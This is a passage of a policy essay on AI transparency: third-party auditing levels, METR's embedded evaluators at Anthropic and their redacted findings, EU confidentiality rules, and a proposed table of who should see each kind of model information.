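For AI, such a right would mainly help with competence and reach. A biologist could request the laboratory data behind OpenAI's SHP2 test and publish an analysis of whether the protein is a good proxy. Another biologist who disagreed could request the same data and publish a response. The right would also help with independence, because the developer would not choose its critics. But it might be too slow, because an application, a dispute and a study could take longer than the model stays in use.

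### Private auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that private organisations check developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They doubt that publication alone can justify trust in a developer, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also don't want to rely entirely on governments for that expertise.

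The auditors would assess the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. They could examine the models' internals, training processes, and records of governance and of how the company allocates its computing power, and they could interview staff. A few members of the team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict secrecy agreement, or an AI tool might summarise it for them.

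Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge a particular system. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and say the most advanced developers should soon reach AAL-2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so a developer determined to mislead its auditors might still succeed under the audits proposed for now.

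Companies could correct factual errors in an audit but could not influence its conclusions. Their boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would expire when those conditions changed, for example after an update to the model, so that a developer could not use an old audit to advertise a new model.

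Such audits would help most with receipt and competence. Independence is harder to achieve if companies hire and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies, that could withdraw accreditation.

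Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI or could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They know the practical problems, but they also stand to gain if auditing grows. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to model their own standards body on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). If the developers controlled the body's standards, auditors could apply them faithfully and still miss what the developers preferred to leave out.

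Auditing does less to increase the number of people who can examine the evidence. Readers of a redacted report could see what the auditor concluded, but critics couldn't re-analyse the evidence unless they had access too.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that Anthropic follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

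Evaluators who work inside a company can look at much more than a finished model. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all the models its staff use.

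A month after the pledge, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and office space. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions, but only in categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

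The first major result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came in November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

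METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Part of the evidence was an internal benchmark index, which had been growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

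Readers can debate the index, but they can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not only the categories Neely describes. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

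In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) inferred from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish, and wanted Congress to demand the full report. The inference may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore interpret it differently, but the redactions prevent anyone outside from examining it.

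### What METR could find, and its independence

METR's access revealed information that readers of Anthropic's public documents could not have known. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

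The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out how uncertain that estimate was. The omission matters because Anthropic uses the pace of research as an early warning of danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the warning threshold.

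METR had also criticised Anthropic before METR staff moved into the company. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and said that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

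In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that any of this amounts to real oversight, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported that other critics object that some evaluators are close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

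Money seems to be a smaller problem for auditors' independence than their need for continued access, which is harder to remove. METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess their most capable internal models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledged that the need for good relations with the companies had affected the pilot's design and some judgement calls. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", contested relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

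METR stands by its conclusions, and because it is open about these compromises, readers can take them into account. A regulator with legal powers would face less of this pressure, because a developer could not end the arrangement at will. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. These teams would have a legal right to stay but might publish less than METR does.

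Each additional reader also creates a risk of leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR's *Updates* reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

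Embedded evaluators therefore greatly improve receipt and competence. They also improve reach when they can publish, though less when the company removes the evidence. EconoTimes quoted Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as saying that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Repeatable tests would partly make up for the evaluators' dependence on the company, because other people could check the results.

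### Lawyers and experts for the defence

The EU gives some outsiders access to unredacted files when it intends to fine a developer. Under Article 8 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, a developer that has received the preliminary findings may hire outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the documents in the Commission's file. The developer must give the Commission their names in advance and may not choose its own employees. These outsiders may use what they read only for that case and closely related ones, and must not show it to the developer or anyone else who hasn't signed the terms.

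This arrangement protects the right to a fair defence. The experts have a strong incentive to look for errors that hurt their client, but if they notice a danger that the Commission missed, the terms forbid them to publish it. They also can't see the confidential internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel. Their access therefore improves competence and independence only where that helps their client, and it doesn't improve reach.

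Under Article 9, the Commission can require anyone who claims confidentiality to justify the claim for each document and to provide "a concise, non-confidential description of each piece of redacted information". If they don't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. These rules apply only within formal proceedings. If lawmakers extended them to Model Reports and the frameworks that SB 53 requires, outsiders could see what kind of evidence had been redacted and argue about whether it should have been.

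### Proposals for reporting to several audiences

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as government. Other developers could use the information to manage their own risks, and policymakers could use it to write more precise rules. Warnings would also reach people who could act on them even if the regulator didn't.

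A later proposal goes into more detail about models that companies use for their own research and operations. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list 15 questions for developers. They give priority to these four:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models in important areas?
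- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Under one proposal, the public would receive short summaries and reports with sensitive details removed, while auditors and regulators would receive the details through secure channels. If a developer had derived an internal model from a public one, it could tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. It could publish a simplified figure for the share of its computing power that goes to internal models, but report the hours of chip use only in confidence. It would update the report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

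Charnock and colleagues leave the exact division between public and private information to future work, and let developers decide for now. They also suggest that developers could base the public report on the confidential summaries that SB 53 already requires. The public would then learn something about risks that California developers now describe only to Cal OES.

They acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify such a report, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record can later be used against them. However, the two versions of Anthropic's August report show that a summary can omit important uncertainty without stating anything false. Only someone with access to both versions, such as an auditor, can reveal the omission.

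### A public list of judgement calls

Even an auditor with complete access may overlook a decision that the developer presents as a technical detail. Martino Lena's proposed taxonomy would address this through a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points at which developers have to make value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would explain what they decided at each point and why, but could still choose differently from one another.

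An entry for OpenAI's SHP2 test, for example, could give the 0.60 threshold, the survey of 14 experts that helped OpenAI choose it, and OpenAI's reason for not setting it lower. If another developer used 0.40 for a similar test, officials and biologists could see the difference. The taxonomy could also cover decisions outside testing, such as Anthropic's choice not to give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1. Martino Lena wants the next revision of the EU's Code of Practice to introduce the taxonomy, and notes that a first version could start from published documents.

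This proposal would inform more people than giving one more expert access to a file. It would carry little risk, since most of these explanations would not help a competitor or an attacker. But developers might answer with empty phrases, as some did in their public summaries of training data. The AI Office would have to reject answers that gave no real reason.

### An audience for each item

The table gives one possible way to divide the seven items. "Disputed" marks items where informed people disagree about who should see the information. The last column lists what a regulator should publish about its own check, whether or not the underlying information is public.

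| Item | Who should get it | Reason | Delay | What the regulator should publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The public: general type. The regulator: full design | Rivals could copy the details, and few safety claims depend on them | Details after the developer retires the model | Whether it compared the file with the model |
| Parameter count (disputed) | The regulator and businesses that build on the model, then the public | It helps rivals estimate the design and cost, but loses value quickly | One year | Whether it counted the parameters itself |
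| Training compute (disputed) | The public: one total. The regulator: chip records | The total reveals little alone and shows which rules apply | None | How it counted, the margin of error and what it left out |
| Training data (disputed) | The public: a summary with the main domains. Approved researchers: the full list and samples. The regulator: the mix | Rightsholders and scientists need the sources; rivals and attackers could use the rest | None for the summary | Which sources it sampled and any overlap with tests |
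| Evaluation results | The public: methods, thresholds and scores. Auditors and the regulator: dangerous questions and answers | Critics need the method; answers could help an attacker | Harmless questions after the test is retired | Which tests it repeated and the scores it got |
| Safeguards | The public: their purpose and overall success rate. Auditors and the regulator: specific weaknesses | Attackers could use an open weakness | Until the developer fixes it | What it tested and whether the fix worked |
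| Incidents (disputed) | The public: what happened, when, and the lessons. The regulator: full logs | Others can avoid the same mistake | Up to 90 days for details of an unfixed flaw | When it received the report and what it verified |

Anthropic counts compute and training information among the commercially sensitive facts it can't share publicly, while Ritchie thinks companies could publish their training compute figures right away. Charnock and colleagues worry that news of a large shift of computing power towards internal research could push competitors to do the same, but a single total published at a model's release would not reveal such a shift while it was happening.

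A one-year delay is only a rough compromise for the parameter count, which the AI Act already requires developers to share with businesses that build on a model. The delay would give the developer a head start and still let scientists use the figure, but a company that kept the same design for its next model might reasonably ask for longer.

The dispute over training data is mostly about the list of scraped domains. Giving the complete list only to approved researchers would reveal less to rivals than publishing it, but rightsholders need to see at least the main domains.

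People disagree about publicizing incidents because early publicity may discourage reporting. But confidential reporting also has gaps. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems attack and has not said whether it told the AI Office about the Australian breach, according to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. If regulators published the date of each report they received, outsiders could notice when a known incident was missing.

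A regulator could describe its check briefly. For training compute, it might report that officials compared the developer's total with chip records for the main training run, that the two agreed to within 5%, and that nobody examined the abandoned runs. A scientist couldn't recalculate the total from this, but would know which part of it was unchecked.
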